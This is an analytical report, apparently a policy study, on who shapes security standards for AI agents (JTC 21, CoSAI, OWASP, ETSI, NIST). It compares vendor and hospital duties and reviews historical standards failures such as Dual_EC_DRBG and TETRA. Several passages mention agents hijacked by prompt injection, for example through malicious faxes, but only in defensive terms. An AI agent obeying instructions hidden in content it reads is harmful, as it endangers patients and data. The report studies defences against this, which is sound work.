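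- A small group of experts who were already active would finish six of the most delayed drafts, then send them to the working groups for final comments.
- If the national bodies voted in favour at the enquiry stage, the standard could be published without the usual second vote.

MLex's *Leading EU AI standard-setters ask to reinstate consensus-driven process* (2025) reported that the leaders of several standards projects asked for the consensus process to be restored. JTC 21's chair then prepared a plan to take the experts' concerns into account, according to ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025).

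The critics had a point about the drafting group. "Already active" isn't a neutral criterion, because the most active experts tend to be those whose employers pay for their time. Some civil-society experts are very active too, though, and CEN-CENELEC doesn't give the group's membership, so its balance is unknown.

The shorter voting procedure may matter more to outsiders, because the enquiry is their main chance to comment. CEN-CENELEC says that when the second vote is skipped, the committee will deal with the enquiry comments in the next version of the standard. Suppose a hospital had read the cybersecurity draft in June 2026 and noticed that it missed a way of attacking an AI agent through faxes. If the national bodies approved the draft and skipped the second vote, companies could gain the presumption of conformity from a first version that still had the gap.

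Hospitals and patients also get no protection from a standard that never arrives. The European Commission seems to think the system is too slow. In October 2026 it proposed changes meant to cut the average time for a European standard from six years to four, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026). The proposal is also supposed to widen participation for smaller firms, which will be harder on a shorter schedule.

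### A company-edited text that did not become the European standard

A dispute over quality management shows more clearly whether access to the committee turned into control of the text. When JTC 21 began to discuss the subject, ISO and the IEC had already published a standard on managing AI, ISO/IEC 42001. A Microsoft employee had edited that standard and was also JTC 21's editor on quality management. An anonymous expert who sat on both committees described "a big push from the US, from Big Tech" to use ISO/IEC 42001 for the AI Act.

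The text had two defects for that purpose. Hallensleben said it covered an organisation and its processes, whereas the Act regulates products. It also treated risk as risk to the organisation, while the Act addresses risks to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. According to the anonymous expert, the ISO definition would have let a company balance human rights against profit. On that reading, the maker of an AI agent could weigh the risk of harming a patient against its own lost sales.

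The expert added that nobody at the international level had challenged the definition until JTC 21 considered it for a legal purpose. This would be expected from participation bias, since civil society is scarcer at ISO than in Europe and the four recognised European organisations have no automatic right to attend. The definition may also have been reasonable for a voluntary management standard and become a problem only when someone proposed to use it as law.

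JTC 21 didn't adopt the text. Its members agreed to go through it line by line, keeping what suited the Act and departing from the rest. The Commission separately judged it unsuitable. The working group that Small Business Standards leads then agreed unanimously on a different draft in October 2025, which became EN 18286. The best-documented attempt to turn an existing, company-edited text into a harmonised standard failed, but the argument delayed the start of the work by more than a year.

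The outcome counts against the idea that whoever brings the first draft always wins. But the Commission was an unusually strong opponent, because it can refuse to give a standard legal effect. The draft's main flaw was also a definition that lawyers could easily compare with the Act. A weak threshold in a technical test would be much harder to spot. International texts remain influential elsewhere in JTC 21's programme. Corporate Europe Observatory found from the committee's progress chart that more than a third of the standards in development closely resembled ISO/IEC ones. Seven of those ISO/IEC standards had a named editor, and six of the editors worked for companies.

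Anyone who buys ISO/IEC 42001 and EN 18286 can now compare them to see how much of the earlier standard's text remains in the later one. Outsiders can only partly check the cybersecurity standard in this way. DIN (2026), the German standards body, offered the draft from €149.80 during the enquiry, so a hospital's engineers could judge what it would require of vendors. But they couldn't see which company had proposed a requirement, or whether an earlier draft had contained a stricter one, because proposals and earlier drafts stay inside the committee.

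## From vendor drafts to shared guidance: what the texts ask of whom

CoSAI and OWASP, unlike JTC 21, publish their guidance on AI agents openly, so anyone can compare what a text recommends for the companies that make agents with what it recommends for a hospital that uses them. Readers can also trace some of the ideas to their source, because several of these texts, or the technology they cover, began inside a single company.

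### Google's risk map at CoSAI

Google published its Secure AI Framework (SAIF) in June 2023 and later added a risk map, which matches controls to risks such as data poisoning. The map split the work between "model creators", who train models, and "model consumers", who build products with them. In October 2025 Google donated the map's data to CoSAI, where an interest group now develops it.

The most visible change is in the roles. CoSAI's map has eight, which its *AI Shared Responsibility Framework* (2026) builds on. A hospital that buys a finished agent had no clear role in Google's scheme but has two in CoSAI's, as a user of the system and as the body that governs its use. Vendors may like that CoSAI's scheme gives customers more duties, but it also separates cloud companies, data suppliers and makers of agent platforms, which makes it harder for vendors to blame each other.

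The framework still uses some of Google's vocabulary. It includes a sample prompt, headed "SAIF Risk Map Integration", for sorting risks under SAIF's categories. Google probably benefits modestly from this, mainly because its staff and customers don't have to relabel their earlier work.

### Anthropic's protocol and the advice written around it

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common way to connect AI agents to tools such as databases, calendars and patient records. Anthropic released it in November 2024 without a standard way to control who could use which tool. A revision in March 2025 added one, and another in November 2025 made it easier to grant narrower permissions. Anthropic gave the protocol to the Linux Foundation's Agentic AI Foundation in December 2025, and the same maintainers kept running it. Both changes came before the handover, so shared ownership can't explain them.

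CoSAI's board approved *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Security* (2026) the following month. The paper credits 28 leads, editors and contributors. Six work for IBM, three work for Anthropic, and only one, at PayPal, clearly works for a deployer. Most of the advice is for people who build, install or connect to MCP servers, the programs that give an agent access to a tool. CoSAI lists the protocol's maintainers as a longer-term audience. One passage lists seven things organisations "must" do, such as verifying each server's digital signature and keeping a list of approved servers.

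A stricter protocol would make some of this work unnecessary. The November 2025 specification, for instance, leaves authorisation (checking what a user or agent may do) optional. One practical reason is that a tool that runs only on its user's own computer may not need it. A US government report, NSA's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), also makes recommendations mainly for adopters, but the agency asks for "clearer protocol specifications" too.

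MCP is a clearer case of first-mover advantage than anything in the studies of internet and phone committees. By the time CoSAI wrote its guidance, so many products used MCP that the practical question was how to use it safely, and nobody was asking CoSAI to choose between it and a rival design. Anthropic gained this advantage by having early users, not by bringing a draft to a committee. Customers gained too. A hospital, for example, doesn't have to pay for a separate connector for every tool.

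CoSAI's paper may now have an advantage of its own, because the AI Alliance, which IBM helped found, calls it "a blueprint" for secure agent systems, and CoSAI is already preparing a second version.

### Okta's framework and the drafts that followed

Okta's framework has had less time to change. The Blueprint Alliance's version, as 林 describes it, is built around four questions: where a company's agents are, what they may access, what they are doing, and how to respond when something goes wrong. Okta describes its own agent architecture as four layers: identity, access, interoperability and auditability. Identity and access appear in both. The alliance's version puts more weight on runtime monitoring and incident response, which other security companies sell.

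Each member may have added its own speciality, or the framework may simply have become more complete. It's hard to tell without Okta's original draft to compare with the alliance's text. The alliance's white paper recommends starting with shared logging and an inventory of agents, not with new login software, which is slight evidence against the idea that Okta wrote the framework to sell its main product.

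Two other drafts reached shared bodies within months. The Agent Control Standard, launched in May 2026, sets out how to enforce rules on agents while they run. Its co-creator, Michael Bargury, is chief technology officer of Zenity, which sells security for agents and has a seat on CoSAI's board. By September the standard's backers had donated it to OWASP, according to the OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026). Bargury also helps lead OWASP's work on scoring AI vulnerabilities. Such work has commercial value, since Intel Capital's *Zenity Raises $125 Million* (2026) presents Zenity's contributions to OWASP's lists as one of the company's strengths.

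The other draft is TRACE, a format for recording which model an agent ran, in what environment and under which rules. Decipher's *Linux Foundation Backs New TRACE AI Security Standard* (2026) reports that OPAQUE, AMD, Intel, Microsoft and a research institute developed it. The Linux Foundation took it over in August, and CoSAI hosts the technical work. By then, its software library had recorded nearly 135,000 downloads in ten weeks, though automated systems often download the same library repeatedly.

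The main argument for this route is speed. In *Securing AI's New Frontier*, Sotiropoulos (2025) argues that formal standards take time, while open communities of experts can respond as soon as a new technology brings new risks. A company that has already solved a problem for its own customers can provide a draft even sooner.

Governments can also supply the first draft. ETSI, a European standards body for telecommunications and computing, based its baseline AI security standard, EN 304 223, on a code of practice that the UK government published in January 2025. Both documents have thirteen principles. Since a government's draft can also carry through to the final standard, a vendor's draft doing so is, by itself, weak evidence that industry captured the process.

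The same people also work on several texts. In *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025), who lead OWASP's work on agents, thank reviewers from NIST, Microsoft, Amazon, Cisco and Zenity. Sotiropoulos, who works at the IT company Kainos, also wrote the implementation guide for the UK code. As with the consortia, this overlap makes agreement between OWASP, ETSI and NIST less informative.

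### Who has to do the work

CoSAI (2025) published three general principles for agents and advised everyone involved to agree on who is accountable before choosing a model. Its responsibility framework goes further, covering 17 components, such as staff training and model safety, in four tables. A party is "accountable" if it answers for a component and, as is usual in such charts, "responsible" if it does the work. Counting the entries gives these totals.

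| Party | Accountable | Responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Organisation using the AI | 7 | 6 |
| Application developer | 4 | 5 |
| Model developer or AI service provider | 5 | 0 |
| Cloud or platform provider | 1 | 1 |
| Agent platform provider | 0 | 0 |

A hospital would therefore be accountable for or work on 13 of the 17 components, more than anyone else. Much of this is reasonable, because the seven it is accountable for include training staff, writing rules on acceptable use and finding AI tools that employees use without permission, which a vendor can't do for it.

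It's harder to see why the tables don't give companies that sell agent platforms responsibility for anything. In all twelve rows that include them, their role is "support". Elsewhere in the same document, CoSAI gives them "primary responsibility" for safety controls when an agent uses a tool. The tables may have started from older material, since the original proposal in CoSAI's repository, *Shared Responsibility Model for AI*, drew partly on work that predated AI agents.

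That proposal also called for input from end users and customers. The finished framework credits nine contributors, and none clearly works for a customer. It lists three of them under Cisco, Intel and Meta and names no employer for the other six. Four months earlier, CoSAI's MCP paper had listed two of those six under ServiceNow and Trend Micro.

The framework is also inconsistent about accountability. Its main principle is that exactly one party should be accountable for each activity, but its table of evidence lists two accountable parties for three of the five layers. In a dispute, a vendor and a hospital could each cite a passage in their favour. CoSAI leaves the consequences of failure to laws and contracts.

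CoSAI illustrates the intended division of duties with the example of a chatbot that leaks personal data after a prompt injection. If the same thing happened to a hospital's agent, the model developer would be responsible for the model's susceptibility to the attack and for documenting its known weaknesses. The cloud company would be responsible for keeping customers' systems apart, and the application developer for guardrails and limits on data access. The hospital would be responsible for classifying its data, deciding which data the agent could access, and responding to the incident.

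These duties depend on an organization's role, so a hospital that builds its own agent on a cloud platform also takes on the application developer's duties. If it runs a freely available model on rented computers, it can rely on others for even less. Oracle A-Team's *At the Crossroads of Cloud and AI* treats security flaws in such a model as generally outside the cloud provider's responsibility.

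CoSAI's *Who's Responsible When AI Goes Wrong?* presents the model developer's duties as filling a "consistent blind spot". These duties go beyond earlier schemes, but a developer can document a weakness without fixing it. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that disclosure duties don't adequately address responsibility shared by many companies, and that agents widen the gap between what model developers and deployers know.

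Two pieces of evidence suggest that vendors are not simply shifting work to customers. First, CoSAI assigns more accountability to vendors as agents become more independent. The user is accountable for an agent that waits for instructions at each step, while the application developer and the agent platform share accountability for one that acts mostly alone. Second, government agencies, which have no products to sell, also address much of their advice to deployers. For example, the Australian Cyber Security Centre advises organisations that use agents to strengthen their own controls and monitoring. Deployers control many of the settings, and an agency can more easily advise a local hospital than redesign a foreign company's model.

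### Thresholds and independent tests

NIST's closest equivalent is SP 800-53, its general catalogue of security controls, which it began adapting to AI systems, including agents, in August 2025. NIST's draft taxonomy of attacks classifies threats and so doesn't assign duties in the same way.

| Text | Who has to act | Measurable thresholds | Independent testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoSAI principles for agents | Developers and adopters | None | No requirement |
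| CoSAI MCP paper | Mainly those who build or run MCP servers | None for how well a control works | No requirement |
| CoSAI responsibility framework | Every party, by role | Test intervals and example response times | Outside audits for cloud and agent platforms |
| OWASP list for agents | Those who build and deploy agents | None | No requirement |
| ETSI baseline standard | Developers and operators | None for how well a control works | A recommendation |
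| NIST control catalogue | Organisation running the system | Mostly blanks for that organisation to fill in | A requirement for systems where failure would do more damage |

CoSAI's framework has the most numbers. It calls for quarterly tests of the controls that let a person override a moderately independent agent. For the most independent agents, it calls for testing the emergency stop every month or after each deployment. In an example table, staff halt an agent within ten seconds of a safety violation, and an auditor could check that response time as well as the test schedules.

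None of the six texts specifies what share of attacks a guardrail has to stop. A reasonable explanation is that measurement is still immature. Attackers change their methods once they learn what a guardrail blocks, so a pass mark of 95% could be out of date within months, and vendors might tune their products to the test. But leaving the number out also spares the authors' employers from failing it, so the omission is consistent with both technical caution and commercial self-interest.

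The uneven treatment of independent testing is harder to excuse. For cloud and agent platforms, CoSAI's example list of minimum evidence includes a SOC 2 Type II report, in which an outside auditor examines a company's controls over several months. The list for model developers includes documents such as test results and descriptions of training data, but none of them has to come from an outsider. A model developer that also sells a finished application would need the audit for that part of its business. Security Boulevard's *The AI Shared Responsibility Gap* (2026) proposes that model companies provide an equivalent report. Such an audit would check whether the company follows its own procedures, but it wouldn't necessarily measure how often the model obeys instructions hidden in a fax.

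ETSI's standard has a firmer rule. Developers "shall" test a system before releasing it, and developers and operators "should" use independent testers. In standards language, "should" marks a recommendation that a company can decline.

### How well the advice matches the authors' products

OWASP's list names ten risks, including hijacked goals, misuse of tools, excessive privileges, insecure suppliers, corrupted memory and people trusting an agent too readily. Vendors quickly matched these risks to their own products. Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications 2026 Is Here* advertises coverage of all ten. Descope, which sells login software, finds an identity control for every risk and concludes that "All OWASP roads lead to identity". *Why Your AI Agents Need an Identity Layer* (2026), from Okta-owned Auth0, reaches much the same conclusion.

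This shows that the list is useful in marketing, but it is little evidence of why OWASP's contributors wrote it. Any accurate list of security problems will match products, since companies build products to solve those problems. Including a risk that nobody could profit from would be better evidence of independence. Misplaced trust is fairly close to such a risk, because Resilient Cyber's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (2025) reports remedies that include clear confirmations and a better interface, which an agent's maker would mostly have to design itself.

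One recommendation in CoSAI's MCP paper more closely matches a contributor's products. The paper recommends trusted execution environments, sealed-off parts of a processor that protect data even from the people running the machine, and names Intel's and AMD's versions. One section says these "can provide" protection and suggests that readers consider them, but a later section lists running MCP servers and clients in them among the things organisations "must" do. An Intel employee helped lead work on the paper. Seven months later, CoSAI agreed to host TRACE, which relies on the same kind of hardware and which Intel helped develop.

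The hardware has a sound technical justification, because ordinary software can't easily protect data from whoever controls the computer. The paper also explains that the hardware doesn't fix flaws in the software running on it, and that some physical attacks still work against it. A vendor concerned only with selling chips might have left that out. The change from "consider" to "must" needs explaining, and the public repository may show who made it and whether anyone objected.

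Adversa AI, which tests AI systems by attacking them and helped lead the paper, is a counterexample. After the paper came out, Adversa AI's *Model context protocol (MCP) risks* (2026) urged readers to simulate the attacks in it on the company's own platform. But the paper's section on controls doesn't recommend that kind of testing. If Adversa AI joined to create demand for its product, it did so mainly through its own marketing.

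Vendors may also have an interest in avoiding controls that make agents less useful. CoSAI's principles warn that relying on human approval "creates critical latency" and advise keeping direct intervention for high-risk or unusual events. The Health Sector Coordinating Council's guide similarly reserves individual approval for critical actions, so the two documents differ mostly in emphasis. CoSAI also advises limiting approvals because people who see too many requests start approving them without reading, a concern that applies equally to nurses.

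### One control in every text: limiting an agent's permissions

Suppose a hospital's agent reads faxes and drafts prescription renewals for a doctor to approve. It needs to read one patient's chart and save a draft, but not to sign the order or open anyone else's chart. If the agent has only the permissions it needs, a malicious fax can do much less damage, whether or not a guardrail catches it.

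CoSAI's principles call for "strict, purpose-specific entitlements" covering data, tools and computing resources, but do not settle who sets them. Its more practical MCP paper says that whoever runs the server should remove write access where read access is enough and use credentials that expire quickly. Whoever builds the tool should limit what it can do, for example by allowing one prepared database query instead of any query. Neither should rely on the AI model to enforce the limits.

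The responsibility framework divides the same job among four parties. The agent platform supplies a permissions system, the application developer builds in the boundaries, the cloud platform provides secure connections, and the hospital sets the rules and monitors use. The hospital alone is accountable for identity and access management.

OWASP adds "least agency", giving an agent no more independence than its task requires. It also recommends permissions that cover a single task and expire, with a check on each action. ETSI requires both the developer and the operator to ensure that an AI system has only the permissions it needs to function. NIST's catalogue has long had a similar rule for people and for software acting on their behalf, and it lets the organisation running the system decide how often to review their permissions.

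Okta's *How to implement least privilege for AI agents* gives almost the same advice, recommending access to a specific dataset for exactly as long as the task takes. Okta would profit from this because it sells software that grants such access. But NIST recommended limited permissions long before vendors sold them for AI agents, so the control itself is poor evidence of vendor influence.

The division of labour between vendor and hospital matters more. If the vendor's agent works only with access to every chart, the hospital cannot enforce a policy that limits access. ETSI's standard handles this best because it places the duty on both. CoSAI's framework also gives vendors part of the work, but holds the hospital accountable for the result.

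Immature measurement is a weaker excuse here than for guardrails, because an engineer can read an agent's permissions from its settings without staging an attack. The settings show whether its credentials last eight hours and open 40,000 charts, or last ten minutes and open one. No single limit would suit every hospital, since an agent in an emergency department may need more charts at short notice. But a standard could require each vendor to publish the narrowest permissions under which its agent works, and a hospital could check them before signing the contract.

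## Court cases and cryptographic standards in which the process failed

A published standard shows who has to do what, but rarely how the people who wrote it behaved. Lawsuits and official reviews sometimes reveal this by bringing out letters, votes and testimony that committees normally keep private. Manufacturers caused two well-documented failures in standards for building safety equipment, and governments had a large part in two others in encryption standards.

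### A question designed to hurt a rival

The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) publishes a boiler code that 46 US states had adopted by the early 1980s. The code requires a device that cuts off the fuel when the water runs low, because a boiler that runs dry can explode. McDonnell & Miller had dominated the market for these devices for decades when Hydrolevel began selling one with a time delay. In early 1971 Hydrolevel won Brooklyn Union Gas, an important customer, from McDonnell & Miller.

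According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *American Society of Mechanical Engineers, Inc. v. Hydrolevel Corp.* (1982), a McDonnell & Miller vice president, John James, was also vice chairman of the ASME subcommittee that interpreted this part of the code. He met its chairman, T. R. Hardin, who worked for an insurer. They drafted a letter asking whether a device with a time delay met the code, and worded it to get a negative answer. Another McDonnell & Miller executive sent it to ASME. The society's staff routinely passed the letter to Hardin, so he answered a question he had helped write. Because he treated his reply as "unofficial", he didn't have to show it to the rest of the subcommittee. An ASME employee signed the reply and sent it on the society's stationery without checking that it was right.

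The reply suggested that a device with a delay couldn't be relied on to stop the fuel in time. An appeals court later pointed out that this didn't follow, since an installer could place the device high enough to allow for the delay. But by then McDonnell & Miller's sales staff had a letter from ASME to show customers, and had told them that Hydrolevel's product failed the code.

Hydrolevel heard about the letter months later from a former customer and demanded a correction. By then James chaired the subcommittee. In June 1972 ASME replied that the code didn't prohibit time delays, but it also "confirmed the intent" of the original letter and added a warning that James had suggested. Customers stayed wary. After the *Wall Street Journal* reported on the dispute in 1974, ASME investigated and decided that its officials had acted properly, without learning that James had helped write the question.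 His role became public only in March 1975, when he testified to a Senate subcommittee. Hydrolevel sued within months, but before the trial it sold all its assets, except the lawsuit, for salvage value.

In 1982 the Supreme Court ruled six to three that ASME was liable. It held that a standards body is liable for antitrust violations by people who act with its apparent authority, even if they act only to benefit their employers. ASME had argued that it should be liable only if it had approved of their actions. The majority replied that such a rule would reward the society for not supervising its volunteers. After a second trial on damages, the parties settled for $4.75 million. ASME also began having several people review its interpretations before releasing them.

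The record shows capture in the strict sense, because it establishes what James and Hardin intended. They needed only to control who explained the code, not to change its wording. Vague guidance on AI agents gives a similar opportunity to whoever decides what it means, such as the assessors in Los Angeles County.

### Recruits at a fire-safety meeting

The National Fire Protection Association, a private body, revises the National Electrical Code every three years. At oral argument in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Allied Tube & Conduit Corporation v. Indian Head, Inc.* (1988), a lawyer for Allied Tube said that 26 states had adopted the code word for word and another 19 with amendments. The code allowed builders to run electrical wires through steel tubing, called conduit. Indian Head wanted it to allow plastic conduit too. An expert panel first rejected the proposal and then approved it, which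 left the decision to the association's annual meeting in May 1980.

Any member who had joined at least 30 days earlier could vote there, and a simple majority of those present would decide. *Understanding "Balance" Requirements for Standards-Development Organizations* (Contreras, 2019) reproduces the court's account of how the steel companies recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against plastic. Allied Tube, the largest American maker of steel conduit, recruited 155 of them, including sales agents, employees from divisions that didn't sell electrical products, and the wife of a sales director. The companies spent more than $100,000 on membership fees and attendance. At the meeting, group leaders used walkie-talkies and hand signals to tell the recruits when and how to vote, and none of the recruits spoke.

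The proposal lost by 394 votes to 390. If all 230 recruits voted against it, the other members supported plastic by 390 to 164, or about 70%. Allied Tube's 155 recruits alone would have been enough to change the result.

Indian Head appealed within the association and lost, then sued. A jury found that Allied Tube had "subverted" the association's consensus process and unreasonably restrained trade, although it hadn't broken the association's rules. The jury awarded $3.8 million, which antitrust law triples to $11.4 million.

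The steel companies may have been partly right about plastic conduit. There was scientific evidence that it was dangerous in a fire, and the association's directors still doubted its safety when they refused to add it to the code between editions. The 1984 edition allowed it, but only in buildings of up to three storeys.

This makes the case a better test of procedure than it would be if plastic had been perfectly safe. A builder has some reason to trust a decision by members who have compared the fire risks, even if some of them sell steel. The 230 recruits added nothing to what the association knew about fires. Their votes also hid what the other members thought, because a four-vote defeat looks like a close argument among them.

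### What antitrust law forbids

Allied Tube argued that it had really been lobbying governments, since so many states turned the code into law. US antitrust law generally doesn't apply to lobbying, even when a company lobbies to hurt its competitors. The Supreme Court rejected this defence in 1988, holding that the protection for lobbying doesn't cover a company that uses its own votes to shape a standard in a private association of market participants.

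Members can still argue for their own interests. In their *Brief of the United States and the Federal Trade Commission Amicus Curiae*, the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission told the appeals court that giving a standards body accurate information about a competitor's safety problems would generally be lawful. But a company may not fill the body with voters who share its interest in restraining competition.

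The ruling has a gap when standards become law, which is where they matter most. Indian Head claimed damages only for sales it lost because the code itself influenced buyers, for example in places that hadn't adopted it, and not for those it lost because a government had made the code law. So a company that distorts a standard may avoid paying for much of the damage if legislators adopt it.

Contreras reads the decision as banning standards bodies from deliberately unbalancing a committee, but not as requiring them to find members from every affected group. In 2004, Congress gave standards bodies a reason to do more by limiting their antitrust liability if their procedures are open and balanced and include a right of appeal. *Remedies and Standard Setting* points out that this protection doesn't extend to the companies taking part.

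The 2004 law doesn't define "balance", although its preamble says that no single group should dominate. This became an issue after NSS Labs, which tested security products, sued the Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization and several of its members in 2018. NSS Labs claimed that they had colluded on a standard that disadvantaged some testers, and had then refused to deal with testers who didn't follow it. The Department of Justice told the court in 2019 that the organisation might not qualify for the law's protection, because NSS Labs said that most members were security companies and only a few were testers. NSS Labs later dropped the suit, which left the question open. CoSAI, with its majority of sellers, could face the same question if a competitor sued it.

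Antitrust law is less useful to hospitals and patients than to competitors. Hydrolevel and Indian Head sued over lost sales, and both wanted to show that someone had kept their products out of the market. Excluding a rival's product is a more direct way to gain than raising the rival's costs, and it leaves an obvious victim with a reason to sue. If all the vendors on a committee agree to make hospitals responsible for a safeguard, no vendor loses sales to another, so none has the same reason to sue.

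A hospital could argue instead that the vendors had agreed to sell a worse product. The law firm Cleary Gottlieb reports in *DOJ Antitrust Division Warns About Product Fixing Risk* that courts have treated some such agreements as automatically illegal, but it describes the precedents as "relatively sparse". The hospital would also have to prove that the vendors meant to avoid competing on quality, and the vendors could reply that they had only described a sensible division of work.

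### A random number generator from the NSA

A standard written by a government agency doesn't necessarily serve the public. Encryption depends on random numbers, and anyone who can predict them may be able to work out the secret keys. In 2006, NIST published a standard with four methods for generating random numbers. The National Security Agency (NSA) had supplied one of them, Dual_EC_DRBG.

The NSA protects American government communications but also intercepts other people's, so it could gain from a weakness that only it knew about. It chose two fixed values in the random number generator Dual_EC_DRBG, and could have kept a secret that let it predict the generator's output. Edward Felten, a Princeton computer scientist, judged it "highly likely" that the NSA had created such a trapdoor. His was one of seven expert assessments in the NIST Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology's *NIST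 Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (2014).

NIST had several warnings about the random number generator Dual_EC_DRBG. It was working with the NSA on a parallel standard for the financial industry, and by 2005 members of the committee writing that standard knew that a trapdoor was possible. In 2006 researchers showed that the generator's output wasn't random enough, which Felten thought should have disqualified it. Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft publicly described the possible trapdoor in 2007. NIST responded to a magazine column about their work by saying that it had no evidence that anyone held the secret needed to use the trapdoor, and no plans to withdraw the generator.

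NIST did not tell people to stop using Dual_EC_DRBG until September 2013, eight years after it learned of the danger. A few days earlier, news organisations had reported on documents leaked by Edward Snowden, which described an NSA programme to weaken commercial encryption and influence its standards. By then, more than 50 products or components that had passed NIST's validation programme included Dual_EC_DRBG, although many may never have used it.

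*Dual EC DRBG and NIST Crypto Process Review* (Kelsey, 2015), an unusually frank account from inside NIST, explains why the agency kept the method for so long. NIST lacked experts in this kind of mathematics and relied on the NSA's. The editors ignored or played down outside criticism, and one of them championed the method. Members also wanted products that already used it to comply with the finished standard. Felten adds that a committee that values compromise will often accept a proposal from one determined member if it "seems harmless".

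The standard let companies replace the NSA's two values with their own. But a product had to include the original values to pass validation, and Kelsey thinks nobody ever used the alternative. This is strong evidence that whoever supplies the default has an advantage, even when the standard allows other choices.

The same problems could easily occur in an industry consortium, where a vendor may know far more about a technology than the other members and already have customers using its design. NIST could not simply have excluded the NSA, because the law required NIST to consult it and the agency had sometimes made standards stronger. Felten credits the NSA with improving part of the Data Encryption Standard (DES) in the 1970s, though it also argued for a shorter key, which made DES easier to break. The NSA had both the most expertise and the largest conflict of interest of NIST's advisers,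 as AI vendors often do in a consortium.

The review committee urged NIST to hire more cryptographers, involve more outside experts and make sure it could reject the NSA's advice. NIST agreed to publish and answer public comments and to keep better records. It also promised to list NSA staff who helped write a document as authors, since it had named some of them only in the acknowledgements. Kelsey warned that changes in procedure were mostly "not enough" without more expertise and a different culture at NIST. NIST removed Dual_EC_DRBG from the standard in 2015.

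Several of the people who exposed or reviewed the failure worked in industry. Shumow and Ferguson were at Microsoft, and the seven experts included employees of Google, Microsoft and Visa. The case therefore supports giving people with different employers the means to check each other's work, rather than replacing vendors with officials.

### Police radios with secret encryption

Police forces and emergency services in many countries rely on radios that use TETRA, a standard ETSI first published in 1995. Dual_EC_DRBG's design was public, but ETSI kept TETRA's encryption methods secret and gave them only to manufacturers and others who signed confidentiality agreements.

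Researchers at the Dutch security company Midnight Blue recovered the encryption methods by reverse-engineering a radio's software. In July 2023, when the standard was 28 years old, they announced that TEA1, one of the original four methods, shortened its key so much that an ordinary computer could find it in about a minute.

ETSI rejected the researchers' description of this as a backdoor and said export controls had determined the strength of the encryption. That is plausible, because governments restricted exports of strong encryption in the 1990s, so manufacturers that wanted to sell abroad had to accept a weaker version. But a police force that bought TEA1 radios couldn't examine the algorithm and compare its real strength with the advertised key length.

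Some insiders knew about the weakness 17 years before most users did. According to a 2006 US diplomatic cable that WikiLeaks later published, a manufacturer that hoped to sell TETRA radios to Iran assured US officials that the encryption used less than 40 bits, although the advertised key had 80.

After the disclosure, ETSI decided to publish all the encryption methods for TETRA's radio link, including newer ones introduced in 2022. Independent researchers can now look for flaws without first extracting the methods from a radio. Police forces with older equipment still have to update or replace it.

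Secrecy may have slowed criminals too, and there is no public record of how often anyone used the weakness. But secrecy works best against people with little money, such as academics and small security firms. An intelligence agency can afford to take a radio apart and has no reason to announce what it finds.

A high price can have a similar but milder effect. Some NIST encryption standards referred readers to documents that private bodies sold, and Felten advised against this practice because it discouraged outside experts from looking for mistakes. The prices of ISO's AI standards and the European drafts raise the same concern.

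### The competition that chose AES

NIST had already run a much better process. In January 1997 it announced that it would replace DES, and in September it invited anyone to submit a design for the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES). Entrants had to publish their designs in full and agree to let anyone use their design for free if it won.

Fifteen designs qualified in 1998, from large companies, including IBM and Deutsche Telekom, and from academics and small teams in several countries. NIST then asked cryptographers to attack them. Entrants had a strong incentive to find flaws in each other's work. At the first public conference, rivals found a serious weakness in Deutsche Telekom's design almost as soon as its designers presented it. Other designs lost support because they were slow or had too small a margin of safety.

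NIST chose five finalists in August 1999 and allowed several more months for public analysis. In October 2000 it picked Rijndael, by the Belgian cryptographers Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen, over finalists from IBM and the American security company RSA. NIST published a long explanation of its choice. An informal poll of experts at the last conference had also favoured Rijndael. The standard came out in November 2001, almost five years after the first announcement.

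The outcome is good evidence that an open contest can overcome the advantages of a famous name and a domestic supplier. When the review committee met in 2014, researchers had still published no practical attack on the full cipher. Vint Cerf of Google, one of the seven experts, called the AES process "a prime example" of openness.

Comparing AES with Dual_EC_DRBG is especially useful because NIST was responsible for both within a few years and had to consult the NSA each time, but used different processes. For AES, NIST judged designs that other people had written and attacked in public. NIST staff wrote the random number standard with the NSA, and left the part they understood least to the NSA.

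One pair of cases can't show how much of the difference came from the process. Many of the world's best cryptographers worked on AES because it was prestigious, and few would have spent three years on a random number generator. A cipher is also easier to judge than most security guidance. Its designers can specify it exactly, and everyone agrees that recovering a message without the key counts as a break.

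Competitions don't catch every flaw early, either. In a later NIST contest for encryption that can resist quantum computers, a design called SIKE reached the fourth round before two researchers broke it in 2022 with an ordinary computer. It had been open to public attack for almost five years. NIST hadn't yet made it a standard, so the contest still worked, but a shorter one might have missed the flaw.

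### Failures that leave no record

How long a failure stayed hidden depended largely on whether the people it hurt could notice.

| Case | Who was hurt | Could they notice? | Time until exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrolevel | A competitor | Yes, it lost customers | About 4 years to learn who wrote the question |
| Allied Tube | A competitor | Yes, it lost a vote it had expected to win | Almost none |
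| Dual_EC_DRBG | Users of the method | No, their products worked normally | 7 years from publication to NIST's warning |
| TETRA | Users of TEA1 radios | No, their radios worked normally | 28 years |

Even Hydrolevel needed luck to prove its case. A former customer mentioned the letter, a newspaper took an interest, and the Senate happened to be holding hearings on industrial standards. If any of these had been missing, ASME's own finding that everyone had acted properly might have stood.

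These cases therefore can't show how often standards go wrong. The Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission counted more than 420 private American organisations with about 32,000 standards in the mid-1980s. The dissenting judges in the Hydrolevel case pointed out that ASME received 20,000 to 30,000 questions a year about its boiler code alone. If ASME had rigged one answer in a thousand, it would have sent out 20 to 30 rigged answers a year, and competitors might never have heard of most of them. A single lawsuit is consistent with that rate, but also with the Hydrolevel letter being the only one.

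There are signs that the known cases weren't unique. Contreras cites a 1983 Federal Trade Commission staff report that described other complaints about people exploiting the fire association's procedures. But complaints are a biased sample, because a company whose product fails on its merits has a reason to blame the committee.

Good standards leave even fewer traces. An honest committee answer about a boiler doesn't lead to a lawsuit, and a cipher that resists attack makes news only when it is as important as AES. Comparing four notorious failures with one celebrated success therefore makes closed processes look worse, and open ones better, than they may be on average. The cases do show that respected bodies with written procedures can fail for years, and that an internal appeal or investigation may not correct the failure.

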